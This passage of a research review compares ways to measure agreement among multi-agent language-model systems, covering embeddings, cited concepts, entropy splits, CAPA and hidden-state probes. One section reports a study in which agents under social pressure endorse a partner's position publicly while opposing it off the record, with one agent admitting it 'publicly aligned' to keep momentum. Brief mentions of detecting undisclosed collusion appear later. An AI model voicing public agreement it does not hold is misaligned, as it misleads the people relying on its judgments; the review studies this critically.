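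Patel also reports an effective rank of 2.17, on a scale from 1 if the three embeddings point the same way to 3 if they are all at right angles, and reads this as roughly two independent chains of reasoning. But any three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2, so the figure adds little information beyond the cosine. A variant of the formula that squares the strength of each direction gives about 1.4 for the same vectors. The number of effectively independent votes depends on whether the agents make the same errors, not on whether their texts look alike, so neither figure measures it.

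The experiment lacks a reference point, such as the similarity between chains of reasoning that reach different answers to the same problem. Patel recommends checking, before relying on an encoder, whether distance between embeddings tracks disagreement in answers. This check matters because Wang and Yang found high scores for agents with different answers.

### Same answers, different cited concepts

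Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared the concepts that models cite instead of embedding their full reasoning. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The models included GPT-4o-mini, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-27B, which Google trained on medical text. For each of the 15 pairs of models, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index of the two lists:

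*J* = number of concepts in both lists / number of concepts in either list

On average, two models gave the same answer to 81.2% of the questions, but the mean Jaccard index of their concept lists was only 0.088. Two lists of five concepts with one in common have an index of 1/9, or 0.11. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of the answers and had an index of 0.093.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can agree without corroborating each other, but their own baseline weakens the argument. They ran each model ten times on every question and compared the lists from different runs, which had an overlap index of 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. Two different models, at 0.088, therefore overlap about as much as one model does with itself, so the low figure is no evidence that different models use different reasons.

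Much of the variation is probably in naming. One run may list "cardiac anomalies" and another "single great vessel" for the same finding, and a comparison of terms would count these as different. The full reasoning varied much less than the lists, with a mean cosine similarity between runs of 0.66 to 0.89. Part of that similarity comes from the shared topic, so the true overlap in reasons lies somewhere between the two measures. To learn whether two models differ, a researcher would have to merge synonyms and then test whether lists from different models overlap less than lists from the same model.

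### When different reasons strengthen a conclusion

Agreement can be more convincing when the reasons differ. If one doctor diagnoses a fracture from an X-ray and another from the way the patient walks, their agreement is stronger evidence than two readings of the same X-ray. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, allow for this in a system for moderating online content. They sort each case by whether the agents' reasons are similar and whether their decisions agree. One of the four resulting categories, "divergent agreement", contains cases where agents reach the same decision for different reasons. The system accepts these decisions by default and keeps all the explanations.

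To test the categories, they used 600 posts from a hate-speech collection that records how much human annotators disagreed about each post. Five copies of one model judged every post, each prompted with a different perspective, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or applying the law.

| Reasons | Decisions | Posts | Mean human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 118 | 0.351 |
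| Similar | Agree | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Disagree | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Disagree | 76 | 0.782 |

Humans disagreed least about the posts on which the agents agreed for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak interpret this as robustness through independent reasons. The result fits that interpretation, but the reasons are not independent in the way the two doctors' observations are, because one model produced all of them from the same post, with prompts that specified what each copy should emphasise. A plainly harmless post could yield five different-sounding explanations because all five perspectives permit it. The comparison with posts where the agents gave similar reasons also rests on only 24 posts, and Wawer and Chudziak call embedding similarity a coarse proxy for equivalent reasoning.

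When agents reach the same conclusion for different reasons, it matters whether those reasons are compatible. Wang and Yang provide data for a rough count. They sorted the 50 correct MedQA answers with the lowest alignment after ordinary debate by fixed rules. In 23 cases the agents followed different lines of reasoning that did not contradict each other, and in only two did they rely on contradictory premises. In most of the others, either an agent wrote no steps or the responses differed greatly in length. Wang and Yang class the 23 as a severe failure, but Wawer and Chudziak's system would treat such agreement as reassuring. Similarity alone can't settle which reading is right, because it doesn't show whether each line of reasoning is sound.

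### Shared observations behind opposed verdicts

Stated answers can also exaggerate disagreement. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. They gave 50,013 pairs of responses to 21 models and asked for an overall verdict on each pair. In separate calls, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and counted a judgment only if it was the same both times.

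Among 19 judges, after the researchers had set aside two with a strong bias toward one position, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, the judges described two answers about home workouts in the same way but split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

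Cao and colleagues explain the split by differences in priorities. They model a judge's verdict as a weighted sum of its attribute judgments:

probability of choosing A = σ(*b* + Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ)

Here *d*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute *k* in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it has no consistent view. The weight *w*ₖ is how much the attribute counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a probability. Weights fitted to two halves of one judge's data were almost the same (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), while weights for different judges had a mean correlation of 0.61. Each judge's priorities are therefore stable, but they differ between judges. Cao and colleagues note that the weights describe behaviour, not internal computation.

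The 85.9% figure depends heavily on which judgments count. When two judges chose different winners, both had a consistent view on only 22% of the attributes. With a single reading of each attribute instead of two, agreement fell to 69.5%. If "no consistent view" counts as a third possible judgment, the pattern reverses, with agreement beyond chance lower for attributes (0.43) than for overall verdicts (0.49), on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many of the attributes that judges assessed most consistently, such as breadth, depth and level of detail, also tend to increase with response length.

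Agreement was much lower on the attributes that matter most for factual questions. Judges who reached different verdicts agreed on 66.0% of judgments about whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% of judgments about factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Shared observations can therefore explain many disputes about style and emphasis, but they explain less when judges disagree about facts.

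### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

All these comparisons use what agents write. Agreement in reasons shows agreement in computation only if the reasons describe how each model reached its answer. But Batra and colleagues' forced-answer test showed that an agent in a debate often favours its new answer before writing any reasons for it.

Bolla and colleagues tested whether the concepts a model cited had influenced its answer. They deleted each cited concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as an influence if the answer changed. In a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer when they deleted the cleft palate and changed it when they deleted the heart defect. Across all models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

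The other 77% of concepts may still have played a role. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them can lose any one without changing its answer. The 23.3% may also be partly noise. Models whose answers varied more between ordinary runs also changed them more often after a deletion, as they would if some of those changes were random. That could explain why deletions changed 39.8% of incorrect answers but only 21.2% of correct ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. A model that is unsure of its answer is more likely both to be wrong and to change its answer. Deleting an irrelevant phrase of the same length would show how often answers change for no particular reason.

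Embeddings are another step removed from the agent's computation, because the encoder is a different model and receives only the finished text. If two agents wrote the same paragraph, one after working through the problem and the other after copying a peer, the encoder would give both paragraphs the same embedding, even though the agents' hidden states would differ because their contexts do. Patel describes representational collapse but acknowledges that sentence embeddings are only a coarse proxy for a model's internal representations. Collapse in this sense is a property of texts, so a claim about the agents' representations requires measuring their hidden states.

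### Public and off-the-record answers

Another approach is to ask agents for a confidential answer as well as a public one. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) placed two copies of a model in a workplace role-play where they had to decide whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to favour opposite sides. At each of five turns, an agent gave a public answer, which was added to the conversation, and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential and which neither agent saw again.

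The experimenters then varied what the first agent knew about the relationship. In some runs, agreeing with the partner would repay a past favour or protect a future one. In others, the added background gave the agent more reason to stick to its role. Baseline runs had no added background. No prompt told the agents to agree or persuade. The experimenters ran every combination of ten models, three scenarios and five versions of the background five times, for a total of 750 runs.

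Without added background, the first agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8% of turns, compared with 39.9% under pressure to agree. With background that supported the agent's role, they differed in only 0.5%, so neither the promise of confidentiality nor extra text is enough to produce the gap. When the first agent was under pressure, the partner's public and off-the-record decisions differed in only 0.6% of turns. The reported standard error of 1.3 points for the 39.9% is too small because it treats all 1,500 turns as independent, although turns in one run belong to the same conversation and all the runs come from three scenarios.

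Models differed enormously. The table covers the runs in which the first agent depended on its partner for something in the future.

| Model | Public and off-the-record decisions differ | Agrees with partner in public | Agrees with partner off the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | 70.7% | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 53.3% | 78.7% | 25.3% |
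| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.3% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.0% | 33.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 8.0% | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Agents with a large gap between their public and confidential answers usually gave way in public and kept their position in private, but DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with its partner more often in private. Pressure could affect agents even when the gap was small. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and confidential decisions never differed, yet it agreed with its partner in a third of turns, up from 12% without pressure. In every model, confidential agreement was also higher than in the baseline, so the confidential answer does not show what the agent would have said without pressure.

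The difference between public and confidential answers also depended on the form of the question. It looked larger when agents had to choose between two decisions than when they rated statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On that scale, the public and confidential ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 6.6% of pairs under pressure, compared with 2.6% in the baseline.

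Some confidential answers included an explanation. In one promotion case, an agent publicly opposed the candidate at first and supported the promotion from the second turn onward, but opposed it off the record throughout. At the last turn it wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" and to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for promotion was still insufficient. This reads like an admission that it complied in public without accepting the conclusion in private.

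Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues reject the idea that off-the-record answers give privileged access to a model's beliefs. Such an answer is another output, from a separate run with a different prompt. It shows how the model answers when the prompt promises confidentiality, not what the model computed while producing the public answer. The prompt also supplies a character with professional doubts, a powerful colleague and a promise of secrecy. A model that has learned from novels and memoirs could continue that story with a private objection even if no such objection was present when it wrote the public answer.

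The explanation about the sponsor has the same limitation. Each confidential run included the public conversation and the background about the sponsor, but none of the agent's earlier confidential answers. The agent could have inferred its motive from that material, just as an outside reader could. Researchers could test this by giving a different model the same transcript and background and asking why the first agent had changed its public position. If the second model offered the same motive, the first agent could have produced its account without access to its own computation.

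## Reading disagreement from answer probabilities

In the earlier example, three agents assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.52 to answer A, and all voted for it. A researcher who can read these probabilities can see the agents' disagreement without repeated sampling, and can also calculate how much of the group's uncertainty comes from each agent's own uncertainty and how much comes from differences between agents.

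### What a top choice leaves out

The loss is easy to see when models give scores. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that rate responses from 1 to 5. In one of its examples, the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.622 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.378. Suppose that for another response it gives 3 a probability of 0.62 and 2 a probability of 0.38. Both responses get a 3, although the second most likely score is 4 for one and 2 for the other.

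Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

expected score = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*)

This gives 3.38 for the first response and 2.62 for the second. In the full method, the judge uses a 100-point scale, and the software converts the result back to the original scale.

Wang and colleagues then checked how often a judge's scores contradicted its own head-to-head comparison of the same two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Expected scores on the five-point scale alone brought it down to 17.1%. Part of this improvement comes from having fewer ties. A tie counts as a contradiction if the judge prefers one response in the direct comparison, and expected scores rarely tie. Breaking ties at random would also remove about half of these contradictions. Expected scores were hardly more accurate than stated scores. On the five-point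 scale, they were closer to the human-checked reference in 45–57% of cases, depending on the judge.

Two judges can have the same expected score but different answer probabilities. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that puts half on 1 and half on 5 both have an expected score of 3. For answers such as A, B and C, an average has no meaning. Comparing the whole distributions avoids both problems.

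### Splitting a group's uncertainty

Semantic entropy applies the entropy *H* to groups of answers, but *H* can also measure how spread out one agent's answer probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

Let *p*ᵢ(*a*) be the probability that agent *i* gives to answer *a*, and let *p̄*(*a*) be the average over all *N* agents. The entropy of this average distribution is the group's total uncertainty. Writing out the average inside the sum gives

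*H*(*p̄*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₐ *p*ᵢ(*a*) log₂ *p̄*(*a*)

Now subtract the average entropy of the individual agents:

*H*(*p̄*) − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *H*(*p*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₐ *p*ᵢ(*a*) log₂ [*p*ᵢ(*a*) / *p̄*(*a*)]

The right-hand side, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence from each agent's distribution to the group's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the agents have the same distribution. Total uncertainty is therefore the average uncertainty within agents plus the disagreement between them.

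If we pick an agent at random and draw an answer from it, the total is our uncertainty about the answer before we know which agent gave it. The within-agent part is the average uncertainty that remains once we know. The between-agent part is how much knowing the agent reduces our uncertainty on average.

In the running example, the average probability of A is (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.52)/3 = 0.673, which gives an entropy of 0.91 bits. The three agents' own entropies are 0.29, 0.99 and 1.00 bits, averaging 0.76. The difference of 0.15 bits is the disagreement between agents, and about three quarters of it comes from the first agent, whose distribution is furthest from the average. The table compares this group with three others.

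| Probabilities of A | Votes for A | Total (bits) | Within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.55, 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 3 of 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The top three groups have the same unanimous vote. The top two also have the same total, so the total alone would not show that one of them contains a disagreement. The last group has almost the same total, but most of it comes from one confident dissenter.

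Copies of a model with different contexts almost always differ a little, so researchers need a baseline for the between-agent part. One option is the value they get when they reword one agent's instructions without changing the meaning.

### The split in debates on mathematics

Qiao, Chen and colleagues used this split to follow debates between two agents on competition mathematics in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026). They paired seven Qwen and Llama models with copies of themselves or with each other, and ran five rounds. They left out the final vote so that accuracy would reflect what each agent had gained from the exchange.

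They sampled several complete solutions from each agent in the same context and counted the final answers, instead of reading token probabilities. The choice of method matters when agents write out their working. Suppose an agent argues for 12 in half its runs and for 15 in the other half, and by the end of each run assigns a probability of 0.99 to the number it argued for. Reading the probabilities at the end of a single run gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. Sampling many runs gives about 1 bit, because it includes the uncertainty about which argument the agent will write.

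Small samples create apparent disagreement. If two agents each choose evenly between the same two answers, their distributions are identical and the between-agent part should be zero. But its estimate averages 0.09 bits with five samples per agent and about 0.02 with sixteen, and the bias is larger when there are more possible answers. The paper gives the sample size as five in its main text and sixteen in its appendix.

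The between-agent part generally fell from round to round in both successful and failed debates, so the convergence of the agents' answer distributions did not indicate that they had found the right answer. The within-agent part separated the two outcomes better. It stayed low or fell in successful debates, and it stayed high or rose in failed ones, which often involved Llama models. A low within-agent part may be a symptom of success rather than its cause, because an agent that can solve a problem will both get it right and repeat its answer.

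Qiao and colleagues call the between-agent part epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, and the within-agent part aleatoric uncertainty, which is random variation. They describe both as working proxies. The names don't affect the arithmetic, but they can mislead. If two agents share a misconception, the between-agent part is zero, even though more information could correct them.

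Pairs of different models disagreed more at the start than pairs of copies, so they had more to learn from each other, but whether they learned it depended on the receiving agent. The researchers then trained agents to make use of their peers, rewarding responses that improved the other agent's next answer and giving less weight to responses whose tokens had low probability. In a mixed pair, the weaker agent's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 54.8% without training to 66.5%, compared with 60.2% under standard joint training. Pairs of copies gained about two points or less over no training. Some agents given the standard training settled into short replies such as "I agree with the other agent's answer", which would bring the between-agent part close to zero even though the agents exchanged no reasons.

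### Agreement beyond chance

The entropy split compares agents on one question and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Testing whether two models tend to make the same mistakes requires many questions with known answers. It also requires an adjustment for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure for this called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA.

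It starts with observed agreement, the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

*c*(obs) = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

The agreement expected by chance uses *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. It assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question,

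*c*(exp) = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) / (*k* − 1)

CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models achieve:

CAPA = [*c*(obs) − *c*(exp)] / [1 − *c*(exp)]

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Positive values, up to a maximum of 1, mean they agree more often.

In a simple example, two models answer ten questions with four options each, and both are always certain of their answers. Each model gets seven questions right, and they are both right on six and both wrong on two. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If the models choose the same wrong option on the two questions they both miss, they agree on 80% of the questions and CAPA is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58. If they choose different wrong options, agreement is 60% and CAPA is 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, compares only which questions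 each model gets right, so it is 0.52 in both cases.

Goel and colleagues use two pairs of models to show why probabilities matter. In the first pair, one model gives an option a probability of 0.49 and the other gives it 0.51, so their top choices differ although they are almost equally unsure. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51, so the top choices match although only one model is confident. The table adds two pairs of identical models and compares CAPA's observed agreement with the between-agent part of the entropy split.

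| Probability of A in the two models | Same top choice | Observed agreement | Between-agent part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | No | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.52 and 0.52 | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | Yes | 0.91 | 0 |

Observed agreement no longer makes the top two pairs look like opposites, but it is nearly the same for both. The entropy split distinguishes them because it measures how far apart the distributions are, whereas CAPA measures how often the models' answers would coincide. Two copies of a model that gave the correct option a probability of 0.52 on every two-option question would have identical distributions but a CAPA of 0. CAPA is therefore suited to finding shared mistakes across a set of questions, and the entropy split to finding latent disagreement on a single question.

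### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA values, so their mistakes were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It also finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a base architecture.

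Some of this may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors* notes that some wrong options are closer to the right answer than others and may attract better models. Two strong models that have each ruled out the implausible options can then choose the same wrong one without being similar in any other way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating how much agreement to expect on each question from the other models' answers. Its measure ranks pairs of models in nearly the same order as CAPA, but CAPA gives higher values.

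Comparing CAPA across levels of accuracy can also be misleading. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each vote as a hidden, normally distributed score that passes a threshold or doesn't, and shows that equal CAPA values can come from very different correlations between these scores. In this model, a correlation of 0.5 gives a CAPA of 0.33 for two agents that are right half the time, but only 0.20 for two that are right 95% of the time. This makes more accurate agents look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

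Most studies from 2026 find that models share errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that in two text-classification tasks, the errors of large language models overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another as with those of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The correlations for human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. High correlations are hard to avoid if error is measured as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who independently say 50% will both be 50 points too low when the event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't.

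Claude and Gemini are two of the strongest model families, and studies conflict on how correlated their errors are. In Kohli's panel of nine, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most correlated errors of any pair. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with those of people in psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments, and attributes this largely to task difficulty. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini were the two best models, and their errors across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12. The average correlation among the weaker models was 0.90. This reverses the trend in Goel and colleagues' data, where stronger models had more correlated errors. That trend is well supported for multiple-choice questions, but it does not hold for every kind of task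 or every definition of error.

### Token probabilities during a debate

An agent's probabilities are available for every token it writes, not only for its answer. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities reveal bad arguments. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed what score an essay deserved. One, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and the other, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-5-mini then graded both agents' reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence, contradictions or an agent abandoning its role.

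Token probabilities separated flagged from unflagged arguments with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The Constructor's tokens were also about 0.05 more probable than the Auditor's through the middle of the responses. The researchers suggest that text supporting a position is more predictable than text criticising one, because a critic has many objections to choose from. A low probability in an Auditor's response may therefore reflect an unusual objection rather than a weak one.

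These figures are probably too high. Keramati and colleagues computed many statistics (means, ranges, slopes and others) over different stretches of each response and reported the one that worked best on each of two essay sets. Choosing the best of many statistics raises the reported figures even if none of them carries information. The statistics were also used to predict another model's opinion of the argument, not whether the essay's final score was right. Because the two agents were told to take opposing roles, the experiment cannot show whether token probabilities reveal disagreement between agents that give the same answer.

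Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, used the same kind of signal to decide whether an agent needs to debate. After its first answer, each agent gets eight uncertainty scores. Four come from the entropy of its token distributions and four from the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Each set consists of the average, the highest value, and the values at the first and second-to-last tokens. An agent that is confident enough leaves before the debate begins. Together with a method for shortening the messages, this cut token use by up to 40%.

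A fixed cut-off worked poorly across models. Chen and colleagues attributed this to differences in vocabulary size, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over *V* tokens has an entropy of log *V*. They therefore made the cut-off proportional to log *V*. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raises this cut-off by only about 13%. The adjustment assumes that real distributions spread out in proportion to the vocabulary, which they acknowledge may not hold. The rule saves work when a confident agent is right, but a confident agent that is wrong leaves before any peer can correct it.

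### Judging panels with identical votes

The most direct evidence that probabilities reveal something the votes do not comes from panels of judges. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used five sets of items on which 5 to 17 language models had each chosen between two options. For each item, they tried to predict whether the majority vote was wrong. They compared several signals:

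- Vote entropy uses only the share of judges that voted for each option.
- Panel entropy averages the judges' probabilities and takes the entropy of the result, which is the total in the entropy split.
- Average doubt is the probability that each judge gives to the option it did not choose, averaged over the panel.
- SCUR, the researchers' own score, combines several warning signs.

SCUR relies on a model of how judges behave. It treats the log-odds that judge *j* gives on item *i* as

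*a*ⱼ*q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + effect of the presentation

where *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the item, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and *b*ⱼ is the judge's general lean toward one option. The software predicts each judge's probability from the responses of the others. The risk score rises when the predicted preference is close to even, when a judge's own probability is uncertain or far from its prediction, and when swapping the order of the responses or changing the instructions shifts the panel. Fitting the model requires no correct answers.

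The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones.

| Items | Vote entropy | Panel entropy | Average doubt | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.693 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.498 | 0.654 |
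| LLMEval² (preferences) | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

Panel entropy beat vote entropy on every set, but by only about 0.04 on average. Average doubt, which doesn't measure disagreement between judges, did worse than vote entropy on MMLU and no better than chance on LLMBar. The last two sets had only 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are imprecise.

A stricter test compared only items on which the same judges had voted the same way. Vote entropy is then identical for every item, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Panel entropy reached 0.610 and average doubt 0.621, which means that, given one wrong and one right verdict with identical votes, the judges were less certain about the wrong one in roughly 61–62% of cases. SCUR reached 0.693. Stated votes therefore leave out information about errors, and the judges' probabilities recover only some of it.

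Some of SCUR's advantage comes from extra queries, since for three of the five sets it also used the judges' responses to altered versions of each item. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the same response, but the human had preferred the other. SCUR rated the verdict very risky because the panel's probabilities on that item were unusually sensitive to the order of the responses. Ba and colleagues could detect this sensitivity only by changing the order.

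### Where answer probabilities mislead

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Many models are not, so an answer with a probability of 0.95 may not be very likely to be right. Poor calibration also complicates comparisons between different models. If one model routinely gives its answers higher probabilities than another, the between-agent part will be above zero even when both use the evidence in the same way. Comparing copies of one model avoids most of this problem because they share any miscalibration.

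Probabilities also depend on how the answer is written. A researcher who reads only the probability of the token "A" misses whatever the model assigns to "(A)" or to the answer written out in words. If two agents tend to use different formats, they will seem to disagree about the content. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which removes such differences from the finished answers but not from the tokens that lead up to them. In one of Qiao and colleagues' debates, between two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, token entropy and accuracy both rose. Treating token entropy as doubt about the answer would suggest that the agents became less sure as they improved.

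The developers of many closed models do not release the probabilities. Researchers can still compute CAPA by giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0, but the result then omits the differences in confidence that CAPA was meant to capture. In the running example, the same substitution would reduce all three parts of the entropy split to zero. Sampling each agent repeatedly can recover the answer distribution, but this requires many more runs, and small samples introduce bias.

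These measures cannot detect an error that all the agents make with confidence. If three agents each give A a probability of 0.95, the total entropy is 0.29 bits and the between-agent part is zero, whether A is right or wrong. Semantic entropy likewise misses self-consistent errors. Equal probabilities also do not show that agents reached an answer in the same way, since the KL divergence between agents can be tiny even when their representations are dissimilar.

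On MMLU, the judging panels' majority verdict was wrong on 23.0% of items. When the researchers kept only the half that looked safest by each measure, the error rate was still 9.8% with vote entropy, 7.9% with panel entropy and 6.2% with SCUR. On the LLMBar items where the panel's average probability for one option was at least 0.8, even SCUR separated wrong verdicts from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.539.

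## Reading agreement from hidden states during conversations

Hidden states at earlier layers and positions may differ between agents in ways that don't affect the answer probabilities. To find these differences, a researcher has to know what to look for in a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers, and researchers usually use a probe for this.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe gives every coordinate of the hidden state **h** a weight and adds up the results:

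score = **w**·**h** + *b*

The researcher collects hidden states from many examples, labels each example, and chooses **w** and *b* so that examples with one label score high and those with the other score low. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training labels is weak evidence, because a probe can almost always match any labels, including random ones, when the vector has more coordinates than there are examples. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and measure accuracy on held-out examples. They need to hold out whole conversations, since two turns from the same conversation share most of their text. They can also shuffle the labels and train again to see how well the procedure does when there is nothing to learn.

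Held-out accuracy still doesn't show what a probe has learned, because the probe can score well using any feature that accompanies the label. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on Gemma 3 27B. They paired yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with both possible answers, and read the hidden state at the word "yes" or "no". The probe cleanly separated true from false answers to held-out questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two inverted answers. The model's own accuracy fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe now scored false answers higher than true ones. The probe had probably learned something closer to "the answer expected here" than to "true". Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's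 training data fixed this particular failure.

### Comparing the hidden states of two agents

Copies of one model compute each coordinate of the hidden state at a given layer in the same way, so a researcher can subtract one copy's hidden state from another's, measure the angle between them, or apply the same probe to both. A different context alone can change the hidden state, so the raw distance between two states is weak evidence of whether the agents agree. A probe narrows the comparison to one property, such as agreement, and can give the same reading for two agents whose hidden states are far apart.

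Subtracting one model's hidden states from a different model's makes no sense. The states may have different numbers of coordinates or encode information differently, as *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. One solution is to fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's, using inputs that both have processed. Another is to train a separate probe for each model with the same labels, convert the readings to a common scale, and compare them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) combined probe readings from several agents to detect undisclosed coordination. Its detectors transferred only partly to coordination that arose without instructions.

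### The spread of repeated samples

An earlier method compares hidden states without any labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled ten responses to a question from one model and took the hidden state at the last token of each, from the middle layer. Their EigenScore measures how widely these *K* states spread:

*E* = (1/*K*) log det(**C** + α**I**) = (1/*K*) Σ log λᵢ

The matrix **C** contains the dot products between all pairs of states, after subtracting from each state the mean of its own coordinates. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of **C** + α**I**, where α = 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If all the states point the same way, one eigenvalue is large, the others are tiny, and the score is very low. For three states of length 1, the score is −4.24 if they are identical, −1.19 if each pair has a cosine of 0.9, and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other.

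A high EigenScore should indicate that the model is unsure and its answer may be wrong. In LLaMA-7B, EigenScore separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of about 0.80 on questions about conversations and 0.82 on questions about Wikipedia passages. A measure of how much the responses' wording overlapped scored 0.75 on both. On trivia questions with answers of one or two words, simple token probabilities did slightly better than EigenScore. EigenScore worked better with hidden states from the middle layers than with those from the first or last layers.

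Later work reduced these figures. Researchers had often marked an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged correctness instead, which matched human judgments much better. EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.686 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.817 to 0.656 in Mistral-7B. Semantic entropy held up better, at 0.760 and 0.712. Answer length explains part of the fall. The old rule often marked long, correct answers wrong because they shared a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

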